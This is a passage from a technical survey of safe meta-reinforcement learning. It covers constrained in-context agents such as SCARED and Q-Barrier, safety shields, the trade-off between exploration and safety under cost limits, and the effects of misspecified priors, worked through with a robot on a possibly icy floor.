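A policy and a multiplier form a fixed point if the policy maximizes $L_\Sigma$ at that multiplier and the update leaves the multiplier unchanged. Moeini and colleagues prove that at every fixed point, the policy meets the limit in every episode and earns as much reward as any other policy that meets it in every episode.

The argument is short. If some episode were over budget, the update would raise $\lambda$, so at a fixed point no episode is. The policy then pays no penalty, and neither does any other policy within the limits. Since the policy maximizes reward minus penalty, it earns at least as much as each of them. The converse also holds, given bounded and continuous returns and costs, an optimal policy that meets the limits, and no gap between the constrained problem and its Lagrangian form. Every optimal policy then belongs to some fixed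 point. (The theorem extends this to every larger multiplier, which fails if the policy leaves budget unused in every episode, because the update then lowers $\lambda$.)

The theorem does not show that training reaches a fixed point, and Moeini and colleagues leave a convergence proof for later work. It limits only expected cost, so a single run can still go over budget. It also does not guarantee the limit in new tasks, because training can enforce it only in the tasks the agent trains on.

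The published pseudocode also departs from the theorem by replacing expected costs with the actual costs of stored episodes. Suppose each episode has a 10% chance of a single slip, which costs 1, and the budget is 0.5. The expected cost of 0.1 is well within budget, but the chance of at least one slip in 50 episodes is 99.5%, so the multiplier keeps rising. This makes training stricter than the formal problem. Training is also looser in one respect, because the multiplier's update sums the worst overrun or surplus of each sampled task, so unused budget on dry floors can offset an overrun on ice.

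### The remaining budget as an input

The policy in SCARED also receives the cost it may still incur in the current episode. This number starts at the budget and falls with each actual cost:

$$B_0=d,\qquad B_{t+1}=B_t-C_{t+1}.$$

The remaining budget returns to $d$ when the next episode begins. Training draws a new budget for each sampled task, from 1 to 15 in one benchmark and 10 to 50 in another, so one network learns to act under many budgets and a user can choose the budget at meta-test without retraining. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) likewise adds the remaining budget to the state, but for agents that learn from stored data. Its simplest version also divides the remaining budget by the discount factor after each step.

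This rule subtracts actual costs, whereas the recursive limit of Ho and colleagues subtracts expected ones. The remaining budget is only an input to the network, which doesn't force the robot to slow down when the budget reaches zero. The policy has to learn to do so from the penalty.

In tests by Moeini and colleagues, SCARED apparently adapted its behavior to the cost budget. It earned more reward as the budget rose in every environment. The cost of its highest-cost episode closely tracked the budget, and nearly all episodes stayed within it. Safe AD, the safe version of algorithm distillation, received the same budget and a target for future reward but responded inconsistently. In one environment, its reward tended to fall as the budget rose.

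### Hazards that the agent finds by hitting them

SafeDarkRoom is a nine-by-nine grid with a hidden goal and hidden obstacles (25 in Moeini and colleagues' example). The agent starts in the centre and observes only its own position. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, stepping on an obstacle incurs a cost of 1, and an episode lasts at most 30 steps. The layout stays the same for 50 episodes, so the agent can remember where it hit obstacles.

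Training and test layouts differ by design. The probability that an obstacle occupies a cell is proportional to $e^{-0.5\,\rho}$ in training and $e^{0.5\,\rho}$ in testing, where $\rho$ is the cell's distance from the centre. A corner is about 5.7 cells from the centre, so the centre is about 17 times as likely as a corner to hold an obstacle in training, and this ratio is reversed in testing. The goals shift outwards in the same way. An agent that had only learned where obstacles usually are in training would expect them in the wrong places during testing.

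SafeDarkMujoco uses the same problem with two simulated robots, Point and Car, which move continuously and have no sensors for goals or hazards. In SafeVelocity, a simulated HalfCheetah or Ant must run without exceeding a speed limit that varies between tasks. The test limits are new but come from the same range as the training limits.

One baseline, Safe AD, imitates the learning histories of PPO-Lagrangian, a standard safe reinforcement learning algorithm. The other two, SafeMeta and MAML with a cost penalty, update their parameters in each new task. Moeini and colleagues report that SCARED's return rose and its cost fell over successive episodes in all the environments, and that it outperformed every baseline. Safe AD came closest in SafeDarkRoom. In SafeDarkMujoco its return improved but its cost did not fall, and with the Ant its cost rose while its return declined. SafeMeta had high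 returns in SafeVelocity but did not reduce its violations.

Longer contexts helped SCARED and hurt Safe AD. In SafeDarkRoom, SCARED needed about 1 million environment steps and 6 million parameters, while Safe AD needed 4 million steps and 25 million parameters.

A falling cost curve is evidence of learning, but it also means that the agent incurs the most cost at the start. This is hard to avoid in the first two benchmarks, because the agent can't detect a hidden obstacle until it touches it. If 25 obstacles were spread evenly over the grid, a blind walk of eight new cells to a corner would hit about 2.5 of them. The per-episode budget applies to every episode, including the first. With a budget of 1, the agent can hardly search for a distant goal in that episode without a serious risk of exceeding it, and may have to stay near known cells. Neither Moeini and colleagues nor the later paper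 on Q-Barrier gives a number for first-episode cost, although it is the figure that matters most for safe exploration.

### Q-Barrier: a check on each action

*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini et al., 2026) builds on SCARED by adding cost critics that check actions before the agent takes them. A shared encoder turns the history and current state into a latent vector. One projection of this vector goes to the policy, and another, $Z_t$, goes to the four cost critics. The critics train in the same pretraining phase as the policy, and all parameters are fixed at meta-test.

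Each critic predicts the cost from an action to the end of the episode. The shield compares the highest of the four predictions with the remaining budget:

$$m_t(a)=B_t-\max_{i}\hat Q_{c,i}(Z_t,a).$$

A positive margin $m_t(a)$ means that even the most pessimistic critic expects the action to stay within budget. A hard filter removes every action with a negative margin, and if none is left it takes the one with the lowest predicted cost. The soft shield, which Kwon and colleagues use in their main experiments, makes such actions less likely instead:

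$$w_t(a)=\pi(a)\,e^{-\max\{-m_t(a),\,0\}}.$$

The shield divides each weight by the sum of the weights to get the new probabilities. If actions are continuous, it samples eight from the policy and gives them equal weight before the correction. ISDAC's filter instead replaces any action that fails with one from a separate safety policy.

As an example of how the shield handles one choice, suppose the robot on the floor has 1 slip left in its budget. The policy's probabilities and the critics' predictions are invented.

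| Action | Policy | Four predictions | Margin | Weight | Soft shield | Hard filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.7 | 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 2.2 | −1.2 | 0.211 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Probe | 0.2 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Slow | 0.1 | 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

The average prediction for fast is 0.975, just inside the budget, but one critic predicts 2.2. This overrun of 1.2 multiplies the weight of fast by $e^{-1.2}\approx 0.30$, but fast is still the most likely action under the soft shield. Each unit of overrun multiplies the weight by about 0.37, so the shield's strength depends on the units used to measure cost. The version that Kwon and colleagues ran is more lenient than the formula because it first multiplies the remaining budget by 1.25, or by 1.5 for Point and Car.

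This critic resembles the belief-conditioned cost critic described earlier. It takes a learned summary of the history as input, and its training target uses the summary after the next observation, so it can in principle credit a probe for what the robot learns from it. However, the cost target stops at the end of the episode, while the reward target continues into later episodes. The critic would therefore not rate a probe as safer if it prevented slips only in the next episode.

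The summary is not an explicit belief, though, and taking the highest of four critics' predictions doesn't make the shield guard against the worst task. A robot that always goes fast slips five times on ice, but one time on average over the prior. Four well-trained critics would all predict one slip, so their maximum would also be one. Taking the maximum makes the shield more pessimistic only when the critics disagree, which may or may not happen when the task is uncertain.

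### The one-step bound and its error terms

Kwon and colleagues prove a bound on how quickly the margin can shrink. Let $M_t$ be the best margin among the candidate actions at step $t$. For whatever action $a_t$ the agent takes,

$$M_{t+1}\;\ge\;m_t(a_t)-\Delta_t-L\,\varepsilon.$$

The first error, $\Delta_t$, is how far the critic's prediction falls below the sum of the cost actually incurred and the lowest cost the critic predicts from the next state. The second error comes from a model that predicts the next latent vector to within $\varepsilon$. This error is at most $L\varepsilon$, where $L$ is the most the critic's output can change per unit of change in that vector. If an action has a margin of 0.3, $\Delta_t=0.1$, $L=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.005$, some action at the next step has a margin of at least $0.3-0.1-10\times0.005=0.15$.

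$\Delta_t$ also includes bad luck. Suppose a perfect critic predicts 0.1 slips for one fast step followed by slow ones. If the robot slips, the actual cost is 1, so $\Delta_t=0.9$. With a budget of 1, the margin falls from 0.9 to 0. The bound holds in such cases but gives no protection, because it allows the margin to fall by as much as $\Delta_t$.

Over a whole episode the errors add up. If the best margin is not negative at the start, the cost exceeds the budget by at most

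$$\sum_t\big(\sigma_t+\Delta_t+L\,\varepsilon\big),$$

where $\sigma_t$ is the extra predicted cost of the chosen action over the cheapest candidate. A hidden shortfall of 0.02 per step adds up to 4 over the 200 steps of a SafeVelocity episode, in which the largest budget is 5. Kwon and colleagues present the result as conditional and do not claim that it certifies the agent's behaviour. A related check on their trained critics, with discounting, found that the predictions were high enough on about 90% of transitions for Point, Car and Ant, but on only 72% in SafeDarkRoom and 71% for HalfCheetah.

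### Results on five benchmarks

Q-Barrier's formal objective limits expected cost averaged over all episodes, while SCARED limits every episode separately. The shield still starts each episode with the full budget and checks actions against what is left.

The table compares the shielded agent with SCARED alone. The two cost columns show means per episode. The last two columns show the percentage change from SCARED to Q-Barrier when Kwon and colleagues varied the budget and averaged over the levels.

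| Benchmark | SCARED cost | Q-Barrier cost | Change in return | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDarkRoom | 1.66 | 0.87 | +54.4% | −44.1% |
| Point | 4.0 (from episode 3) | 2.99 (from episode 3) | +36.3% | −2.1% |
| Car | 2.95 (from episode 2) | 2.37 (from episode 2) | +10.1% | −1.0% |
| Ant | 1.34 | 0.34 | +31.0% | −74.2% |
| HalfCheetah | 1.84 | 0.35 | −39.1% | −81.3% |

Return was higher in four of the five benchmarks, and average cost was equal or lower in all five. In SafeDarkRoom, mean return rose from 0.62 to 0.90, and with a budget near 1, Q-Barrier collected a total return of more than 40, while SCARED collected less than 10. Average cost exceeded the limit only when the budget was close to zero. Most benchmarks had fairly loose budgets. In Point and Car, the budgets were between 10 and 50, while the typical cost per episode was 2 to 4.

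For Point and Car, the averages in the first two columns leave out the opening episodes. Q-Barrier had a higher cost than SCARED in the first two episodes with Point and in the first with Car. After those episodes, it reduced cost by 25% with Point and 20% with Car, but over all episodes in the budget tests the reductions were only 2% and 1%. If the two sets of figures come from comparable runs of 15 episodes, Q-Barrier's cost exceeded SCARED's by roughly 6 in each of the first two episodes with Point and by nearly 8 in the first with Car. The higher cost may still be within budget, and it came with higher early returns, but it is a drawback for an agent meant to be safe while it explores.

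HalfCheetah is the other exception. Its latent model had the largest prediction error of the five, which Kwon and colleagues suggest may explain the agent's excessive caution there. In about a fifth of decisions made with budget left, none of the sampled actions had a non-negative margin, and sampling 16 actions instead of 8 did not help. The soft shield must still take an action, so 26% of the actions taken in HalfCheetah had a negative margin, compared with 1% to 5% in the other environments. The hard filter gave a higher return and a higher cost there, probably because small errors in the critic can move an action across the threshold. In most of the other environments, the two versions performed about equally.

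Tests on SafeDarkRoom separate the effect of the shield from the effect of the better representation that comes with it. Q-Barrier trains its critics and also trains its encoder to predict the next latent vector, reward and cost.

| Version | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| SCARED | 0.625 | 1.660 |
| Prediction training, no shield | 0.808 | 2.002 |
| Shield, no prediction training | 0.770 | 1.747 |
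| Full Q-Barrier with one critic | 0.770 | 1.240 |
| Full Q-Barrier with four critics | 0.898 | 0.920 |

Either part alone raised the return but left the cost slightly above SCARED's. The cost fell only when the shield used a critic with a good representation. Taking the highest of four predictions lowered it further, although using two critics gave a cost of 1.360, higher than with one.

The length of the training histories also mattered. Kwon and colleagues trained one version of the agent on histories of about 10 episodes and another on about 50. In the tenth test episode, the version trained on shorter histories had the lower cost, 1.1 against 2.4. By the fiftieth, its cost had risen to 4.7, while the other version's had fallen to 0.6. The Point and Car agents, trained on histories of about 20 episodes, also got worse when they ran for longer. Point's cost rose from 1.7 in episode 20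 to 11.5 in episode 100, and Car's return fell from 0.91 to 0.04 by episode 50. Both agents read only the latest 1,500 steps, as in training, so limiting the length of the input did not prevent the decline. A Bayesian agent would not be expected to get worse as it gathered more evidence about an unchanging task.

### Correcting the policy between episodes

Safe AD did poorly as a baseline partly because it imitated PPO-Lagrangian, which learns under a fixed cost limit. Those learning histories don't show how to search for a hidden task at low cost or how to act when little budget remains. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) replaces PPO-Lagrangian with a teacher designed for the purpose. The teacher sees only what the student will see. It searches more widely when it has more budget left and avoids places where it has already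 incurred a cost. It switches to the best behaviour it knows that fits the remaining budget after the first reward in the navigation tasks, or after the first cost in the velocity tasks, where it discovers the speed limit by exceeding it.

The same paper adds a correction at meta-test, called A-Lag. A small extra network predicts the immediate cost $\hat c(a)$ of each action, and the agent samples from

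$$\pi_\lambda(a)\;\propto\;\pi(a)\,e^{-\lambda\,\hat c(a)}.$$

After each episode, $\lambda$ rises in proportion to the overrun if the episode went over budget, and falls towards zero if it did not. The network's parameters don't change. Kwon and colleagues prove that, for a fixed history, increasing $\lambda$ never increases the expected predicted cost of the next action. The proof does not cover the cost of the whole episode, because different actions lead to different histories. Unlike Q-Barrier, A-Lag does not account for an action's later costs.

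With A-Lag, the mean cost per episode was lower than with Safe AD alone in all five environments, but the mean final return was lower in four. Since the multiplier $\lambda$ starts at zero in every new task, the correction has no effect in the first episode. If the imitated policy ran at full speed on ice, the robot would slip five times on average before $\lambda$ changed.

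## What caution costs in information and reward

The lower returns with A-Lag may be an unavoidable result of a stricter limit, or the agent may have given up reward without becoming any safer. Distinguishing the two requires comparing the agent's return with the highest return any agent could achieve under the same limit.

### The reward that each limit allows

Let $R(d)$ be the highest expected reward of any policy whose expected cost is at most $d$ in every task:

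$$R(d)=\max_\pi\;\mathbb E_{z\sim p}\big[V_r^z(\pi)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_c^z(\pi)\le d\;\text{ for every }z.$$

The graph of $R$ against $d$ shows the exploration–safety trade-off. It never falls as $d$ grows, because a looser limit still allows every policy that a stricter one allowed. It also never gets steeper, because the agent can choose between two policies by tossing a coin, which gives it the average of their rewards and, in each task, the average of their costs.

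In the floor example, only the icy task restricts the robot. The table compares this robot with one that can see which floor it is on.

| Limit on expected slips | Best reward, floor hidden | Best reward, floor visible | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 8.8 | 4.8 |
| 0.05 | 5.96 | 8.81 | 2.85 |
| 0.1 | 7.92 | 8.82 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 9.04 | 9.04 | 0 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Raising the slip limit from 0 to 0.1 adds 3.92 to the reward, because the robot can then probe the floor to find out whether it is icy. The probe shows a dry floor four times in five, and the robot can then run for nine steps at no risk. Raising the limit from 0.1 to 1 adds only 1.12. Most of that gain comes from the step that a robot on a dry floor saves by not probing, and the rest comes from a few fast steps on ice. Above a limit of 1, each additional slip allowed adds 0.24.

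The last column shows how much reward the robot loses by not knowing the floor's condition. The loss is large when the limit is strict and disappears at a limit of 1, where the robot that runs until its first slip does as well as one that can see the ice.

The steep start of the curve depends on the probe. Without the probe, a robot with a limit of 0.1 slips could do no better than run until its first slip in one episode out of ten and go slowly in the others, for an average reward of 4.50. It would need a limit of 0.78 slips to earn 7.92. A designer may gain more by giving the robot a gentle way to test the floor than by relaxing the limit.

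Moeini and colleagues traced a curve of this kind for one trained agent by varying SCARED's budget. Such a curve can lie well below $R(d)$, because an agent may stay within its limit without finding the best way to learn under it.

### Caution that keeps itself in place

Suppose the robot has a safety filter that requires a safety value of at least 0.95. At the prior, the first fast step has a value of 0.90, so the filter blocks it. Two clean fast steps would raise the value to 0.971, and the filter would then let the robot run. But the robot can't take those steps, so it goes slowly. Slow steps leave its belief at 0.2, so the filter blocks the fast step every time. On a dry floor that lasts for 100 episodes, the robot earns 400, whereas it would have earned 999 with a single probe at the start.

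The filter allows the probe, which has a safety value of 0.98, but a robot that does not plan for its next belief has no reason to propose it.

If the robot cares only about immediate reward, the designer cannot make it probe first by choosing a different threshold. Any threshold above 0.90 makes it go slowly forever, and any threshold between 0.5 and 0.90 makes it run until it falls.

ISDAC has a similar weakness. Li and colleagues give its actor no separate reward for information, and neither the reward critic nor the safety critic accounts for what the agent will learn from an action. The actor's bonus for randomness may make the robot probe by accident. However, the filter replaces a rejected fast step with the action that has the highest safety value, and on the floor that is the slow step, which is the only action that reveals nothing.

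*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) points out that filters in general are easy to add to an existing algorithm but can make its exploration arbitrarily bad. ISDAC's filter runs during meta-training too, so the problem can also affect training. If the safety critic wrongly rates an action as dangerous, the filter keeps the experience that would correct the critic out of the data.

Even without a filter, training can produce an agent that never looks for information. *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices* (Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) attributes this to a chicken-and-egg problem. An agent learns to explore only if it already makes good use of what it finds, but it can't learn to use information well until its exploration provides some.

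The floor example shows how this happens. Suppose each slip reduces the return by 10, and early in training the robot always goes slowly, whatever a probe reveals. Going slowly for ten steps earns 4, while probing and then going slowly earns $3.6-0.2=3.4$, so training discourages the probe. A robot that probed and adjusted its speed to the result would earn 7.72, but neither habit raises the return until the robot has learned both.

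Liu and colleagues observed such a failure in a simulated 3D room. The agent earns 1 point for collecting the object with the requested shape and the colour named on a sign behind a barrier, and loses 1 point for collecting a wrong object. If the three possible colours are equally likely, an agent that picks the right shape but guesses the colour loses a third of a point on average, so an agent that hasn't read the sign does better to touch nothing. The agents that learned exploration and task performance together, including VariBAD, never learned to read the sign. They avoided all the objects and earned close to zero, although reading the sign carried no penalty.

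### Whether safe actions can separate the tasks

An action can help distinguish task $z$ from task $z'$ only if its outcomes have different probabilities in the two tasks, that is, if $P_z(o\mid x,a)\ne P_{z'}(o\mid x,a)$. What the agent can learn within its safety limit depends on which actions have this property and how much of the limit each one uses.

In the easiest case, the robot can tell the tasks apart through harmless actions. The sign in the 3D room is an example, but such evidence is often noisy. Suppose the robot's foot slides a little, without a slip, on 30% of slow steps on ice and on 10% of slow steps on a dry floor. Each slow step without a slide multiplies the odds of ice by $0.7/0.9$. After four such steps, the belief in ice is 0.084 and a fast step has a safety value of 0.958, which is above the filter's threshold of 0.95, so the robot may run.

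So far the robot has risked nothing, but on 24% of icy floors it also gets four steps without a slide and then runs on ice. To keep its expected cost on ice below 0.1 with this kind of rule, it has to wait for seven steps without a slide, which leaves only three steps for running. Under a limit of zero it can never run, because noisy evidence never rules ice out completely. Gathering information without risking a slip therefore takes time, and it takes more as the limit gets stricter.

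On the original floor, only fast steps and probes distinguish the tasks, and both can cause a slip on ice. An agent with a slip limit of zero will therefore never learn which task it is in. To become certain, an agent must accept at least the 0.1 expected slips of a probe.

Sometimes the agent doesn't need to work out which task it faces, because the same policy is best for all of them. With a limit of 5 slips, running is best on both floors. If slow steps earned as much as fast ones, going slowly would be best on both.

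The hardest case is when no action is safe in every task. Suppose an agent must open one of two doors, one of which hides a trap. If it opens the left door with probability $q$, its chance of hitting the trap is $q$ when the trap is on the left and $1-q$ when it is on the right. The larger of these is at least 0.5, so no policy meets a per-task limit below 0.5, and $R(d)$ does not exist for such limits.

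If the agent may decline to open either door, declining is a jointly safe policy, but the agent earns no reward and learns nothing about which task it is in. Suppose instead that it can listen for a hint that is right 85% of the time. If it listens and then opens the door that sounds safe, it hits the trap with probability 0.15 in either task. This policy meets a limit of 0.15 in both tasks, even though neither door is safe in both, because the agent uses the hint to choose the door.

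### Starting from a jointly safe policy

Ni and Kamgarpour show how an agent can start with a jointly safe policy and improve it without exceeding the safety limit. In training, their algorithm samples many tasks and keeps a smaller set that represents the rest. It measures the distance between two tasks by the largest difference in their rewards, constraint values, starting distributions or transition probabilities. If the retained tasks may not cover enough of the prior, the algorithm doubles the number of samples and tries again.

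For each retained task, the algorithm learns a policy that is nearly optimal and exceeds the limit by little or nothing. It also learns one policy $\pi_s$ that meets the constraint in all the retained tasks with a margin $\xi$. This requires the earlier assumption that some policy has such a margin in every task of the family. The algorithm stores the expected reward and constraint value of each specialized policy in its own task, and those of $\pi_s$ in the same task.

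The proven guarantee requires a lot of simulation. The probability of failure is at most $26\delta+9\delta\ln C$, where $C$ is the number of tasks needed to cover most of the prior and $\delta$ is a parameter of the algorithm. If $C=10$, a guarantee with 95% probability requires $\delta\approx 0.001$, and the algorithm then starts by sampling about 40 million tasks.

In the new task, the algorithm picks the specialized policy $\pi_l$ with the highest stored reward. It does not run this candidate outright, but uses the mixture

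$$\pi=(1-\alpha)\,\pi_s+\alpha\,\pi_l,$$

which means that it chooses one of the two policies at random at the start of each episode and follows it to the end. At first $\alpha=0$, so only the safe policy runs. After each episode, the algorithm compares the average reward and constraint value so far with the stored predictions for the mixture. If they differ by more than chance and approximation error could explain, it discards the candidate and tries the one with the next highest reward. If they keep agreeing, it raises $\alpha$ in stages until the candidate runs almost all the time.

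The first increase has to be safe however bad the candidate is. Ignoring approximation errors, it is

$$\alpha_1=\frac{v_s}{v_s+2/(1-\gamma)},$$

where $v_s$ is the margin of the safe policy. Because the constraint value of one step is never below $-1$, no candidate can total less than $-1/(1-\gamma)$, and the margin of $\pi_s$ is more than enough to make up for that. With $\gamma=0.9$ and a margin of 1, $\alpha_1$ is about 0.048. The algorithm may raise $\alpha$ for the first time only after

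$$\frac{32\ln(4K/\delta)}{(1-\gamma)^2v_s^2}$$

episodes, where $K$ is the planned total. With $\delta=0.001$ and a million planned episodes, that is about 70,000 episodes of the safe policy, and four times as many if the margin is half as large.

To explore safely and find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum, the algorithm needs a number of samples that grows as $C/\big(\xi^2\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^5\big)$, up to logarithmic factors. Here $C$ is now the number of tasks needed for all but a fraction $\delta$ of the prior to lie within a distance of $\xi\varepsilon(1-\gamma)^3$ of one of them. The bound depends on how varied the tasks are, not on the number of states and actions. In a family with one hidden parameter, $C$ is roughly proportional to one over that distance, so halving the margin $\xi$ multiplies the bound by about eight. Ni and Kamgarpour also construct families in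 which every algorithm needs this many samples, up to logarithmic factors. With many hidden parameters spread evenly over their ranges, $C$ becomes so large that training helps little.

With high probability, every mixture the algorithm runs meets the limit on expected cost, but a single episode can still exceed that limit. On the floor with a limit of 1 slip, going slowly is jointly safe. The robot can slip at most 10 times under any candidate, so it may use any candidate with probability 0.1. The candidate with the highest predicted reward goes fast throughout. On ice, the mixture has an expected cost of 0.5 per episode and meets the limit, but in one episode out of ten the robot goes fast for all ten steps and slips about five times.

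Those falls are also how it discovers the ice. Slow steps and rewards look the same on both floors, so the comparison can fail only on cost, and only after at least one episode at full speed. Identifying the ice therefore involves about five slips or more, compared with 0.1 for a probe. As in posterior sampling, each candidate is the best policy for a known task, so none probes. The candidates also depend only on the physical state, so they could react to a probe only if that state included its result.

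The experiment, which is more favourable to the method, uses a seven-by-seven grid with a hidden noise level $i$, drawn from a normal distribution centred on 0.3 and truncated at 0 and 0.5. The agent moves as intended with probability $1-i$ and in a random direction otherwise. It receives a reward of 10 for every step after it reaches the goal. Entering certain cells in the third and fifth columns incurs a cost of 10, and the expected discounted cost must be at most 1.5. The best policy takes a shortcut between the dangerous cells when noise is low and a longer route along the edge when noise is high.

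Any policy that meets the limit at the highest noise level also meets it at lower ones, so Ni and Kamgarpour use the best policy for $i=0.5$ as the safe one. They compare their algorithm with an earlier safe meta-learning method and two methods that have no training phase, all starting from the same safe policy. Over ten test tasks, every method stayed within the limit. Relative to the optimal policy, their algorithm lost about half as much reward as the best of the other methods.

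Noise also affects how the safe policy moves, so running it reveals something about the task at no extra risk. The algorithm can reject some candidates before trying them. This is the favourable case, in which safe actions distinguish the tasks and the designer knows in advance which task is most dangerous.

### Looking for information on purpose

On the floor, a probe is the best source of information. Under its prior, the robot has 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the floor. A probe removes all of it and causes 0.02 slips on average, or 36 bits per slip. A fast step removes 0.27 bits and causes 0.1 slips on average, or 2.7 bits per slip. Even an agent that planned only one step ahead would choose the probe over a slow step if it earned a reward of more than about 0.55 for each bit. Several algorithms add an incentive of this kind.

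ActSafe makes learning the only aim of its first phase. It learns a model of the dynamics together with a measure $\sigma$ of how uncertain the model is in each situation. The practical version solves

$$\max_\pi\max_{f}\;\mathbb E_{\pi,f}\Big[\sum_t\|\sigma(s_t,a_t)\|\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\max_{f'}J_c(\pi,f')\le d,$$

where $f$ and $f'$ range over the models that fit the data. The agent goes where its model is least certain, provided that even the most pessimistic model predicts an acceptable cost. As it learns, the pessimistic predictions fall and more policies become permissible. After a fixed number of episodes, it switches to maximizing reward under the same constraint.

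Unlike a filter, ActSafe expands the set of policies it can show to be safe. As and colleagues point out that the best policy may lie outside the initial set, and that an agent that optimizes only for reward may never collect the data needed to show that this policy is safe. They prove that, under smoothness assumptions, their algorithm stays within the limit in every episode with high probability and finds a nearly optimal policy among those it can reach by safe expansion. Like CERL and SBSRL, it has to start from a policy known to be safe.

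With a limit of 0.1 on the floor, an agent of this type would probe once in its first episode. In a later episode it would go fast if the floor was dry. But the algorithm does not update $\sigma$ during an episode. With a limit of 1, it could therefore count the same uncertainty ten times and spend the whole episode probing, even though the first probe resolves that uncertainty. It would also learn nothing from costs that do not affect the state, since it assumes it already knows the cost function.

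In two simulated balancing problems, ActSafe explored without incurring any safety cost, while a version without pessimism incurred some. Pessimism also lowered the final reward. As and colleagues also tested ActSafe on Safety Gym tasks with camera images, after 200,000 warm-up steps in which unsafe behaviour carried no penalty. It incurred far lower safety costs than LAMBDA and earned slightly less reward. When rewards were sparse, it did much better than a version that pursued only reward, and it exceeded the safety limit only once, in one of the three tasks.

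Vignola and colleagues object that a phase of pure exploration gives up reward early on, and that bonuses for information need careful tuning. Their algorithm, SBSRL, instead maximizes reward while requiring each policy to collect a minimum amount of information. If the policy with the highest reward already collects enough, the requirement changes nothing. On the floor with a limit of 0.1, the requirement would rule out going slowly the whole way, so the robot would probe.

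Both algorithms try to reduce uncertainty about the dynamics in general. In a family of tasks, much of what the agent could learn may be irrelevant. DREAM, the algorithm that Liu and colleagues propose, first works out which information matters. During training it knows which task it is in. An encoder turns the task's identity $\mu$ into a vector $z$, and a policy learns to perform the task given $z$. The two maximize

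$$\mathbb E\big[V(z;\mu)\big]-\lambda\,I(z;\mu),$$

where $V$ is the expected reward and $I(z;\mu)$ measures how much $z$ reveals about the task. The second term removes anything that does not help to earn reward, such as the colour of the walls.

A separate exploration policy learns to recover $z$ from experience. If $\tau_{:t}$ is its record after $t$ steps and $q(z\mid\tau_{:t})$ is a learned estimate of the probability of $z$, its reward for a step, averaged over $z$, is

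$$\log q(z\mid\tau_{:t+1})-\log q(z\mid\tau_{:t})-c,$$

with a small charge $c$ for time. On the floor, the first probe would earn this reward and a second would earn nothing. The exploration policy no longer depends on whether the agent can already use what it finds, which breaks the circle in training. At meta-test, the agent explores for one episode, infers $z$ and performs the task in later episodes.

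DREAM was the only method that learned to read the sign in the 3D room. In grid worlds, it also learned to consult a map and to ignore buses that led nowhere useful. Across the benchmarks, it earned 90% higher returns than earlier methods, including PEARL and VariBAD. Liu and colleagues argue that standard tasks, such as running at a hidden target speed, test exploration poorly because trying different speeds is already the best way to learn. That criticism also applies to the running tasks used to test ISDAC.

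But DREAM's exploration policy has no cost limit. If stamping on the floor revealed the ice as reliably as a probe but always caused a fall on ice, both actions would earn the same exploration reward. The proof that DREAM finds an optimal policy also assumes ergodicity, which roughly means that the agent can always get back to any state. An agent that can break itself violates that assumption, although DREAM did well in some test problems that violated it. A natural next step would be to add a per-task cost limit to the exploration phase. DREAM's encoder, like PEARL's, would then have to learn from costs as well as rewards.

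In their published experiments, none of these information-seeking methods had to identify a hidden cost function that varied between tasks. ActSafe and SBSRL each learned one task at a time. In DREAM's 3D room, the penalty for an object depended on the hidden task, but it was part of the reward, with no separate limit. Ni and Kamgarpour came closer, because hidden noise changed the risk of the shortcut, but the dangerous cells were the same in every task. SCARED and Q-Barrier were tested with hidden obstacles and speed limits that varied between tasks, but neither has a separate incentive to seek information. A good test of such an incentive would offer an easy but slightly risky way to identify the hidden costs, as the probe does on the floor. SafeDarkRoom offers no such option.

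## When the belief is wrong or the task changes

A probe protects the robot only if the robot interprets the result correctly and the floor does not change afterward. The expected costs and safety values so far mostly assume a correct belief. The belief can be wrong because the prior was wrong, because the encoder processed the evidence incorrectly, or because the task changed after the agent had identified it. Each error raises cost in a different way.

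### A wrong prior

Suppose 40% of floors are icy, but the designer assumed 20%. The always-fast robot behaves as before but now averages $0.4\times 5=2$ slips, twice the number the designer approved. A limit that holds in every task still holds. The robot that probes before choosing a speed still slips 0.1 times on ice, though its average reward falls from 7.92 to 6.84. For the always-fast robot, CVaR at level 0.5 would have given the correct average of 2 slips, because that level allows for ice being twice as likely as the prior suggests.

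A limit on every task covers only the tasks the designer listed. A policy that is jointly safe on dry and icy floors has no safety guarantee on oily floors where even slow steps slip. The tests of SCARED included a milder case, in which shifted obstacle layouts put familiar hazards in places where they were rare in training.

A wrong prior can also change what the agent does. *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues, 2021) bounds the effect on reward for posterior sampling that redraws its guess at every step. Over $H$ steps, the wrong prior changes the expected reward by at most $2H^2\epsilon B$. Here $\epsilon$ is the total-variation distance between the true and assumed priors, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event, and $B$ is the largest possible gap between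 the mean rewards of two actions. In the worst case, growth with $H^2$ is unavoidable. On the floor, with $H=10$, $\epsilon=0.2$ and $B=1$, the bound is 40, although no policy can earn more than 10. The bound is informative only if the designer's error about ice is below 0.05.

Simchowitz and colleagues point out that a prior with only a "grain of truth", some small probability on the true task, offers little assurance in short tasks. The common argument that such a prior is enough relies on evidence eventually correcting the rest, which is even less reassuring if the agent has to fall to get that evidence.

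Their result covers algorithms whose action probabilities change gradually with the belief, which excludes a safety filter with a sharp threshold. With a threshold of 0.95, the filter blocks a fast step at a belief of 0.101 and allows it at 0.099. A tiny error in the prior can therefore decide whether the robot moves slowly forever or takes fast steps until it slips.

### An overconfident encoder

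Suppose the prior is right, but the encoder assigns ice a probability of 0.02 when the evidence supports 0.2. The estimated safety value of a fast step is then 0.99 instead of 0.90, so the step passes a filter set at 0.95. The robot can run until its first slip, at a cost of 0.999 on ice, even though the filter should have allowed nothing riskier than a probe.

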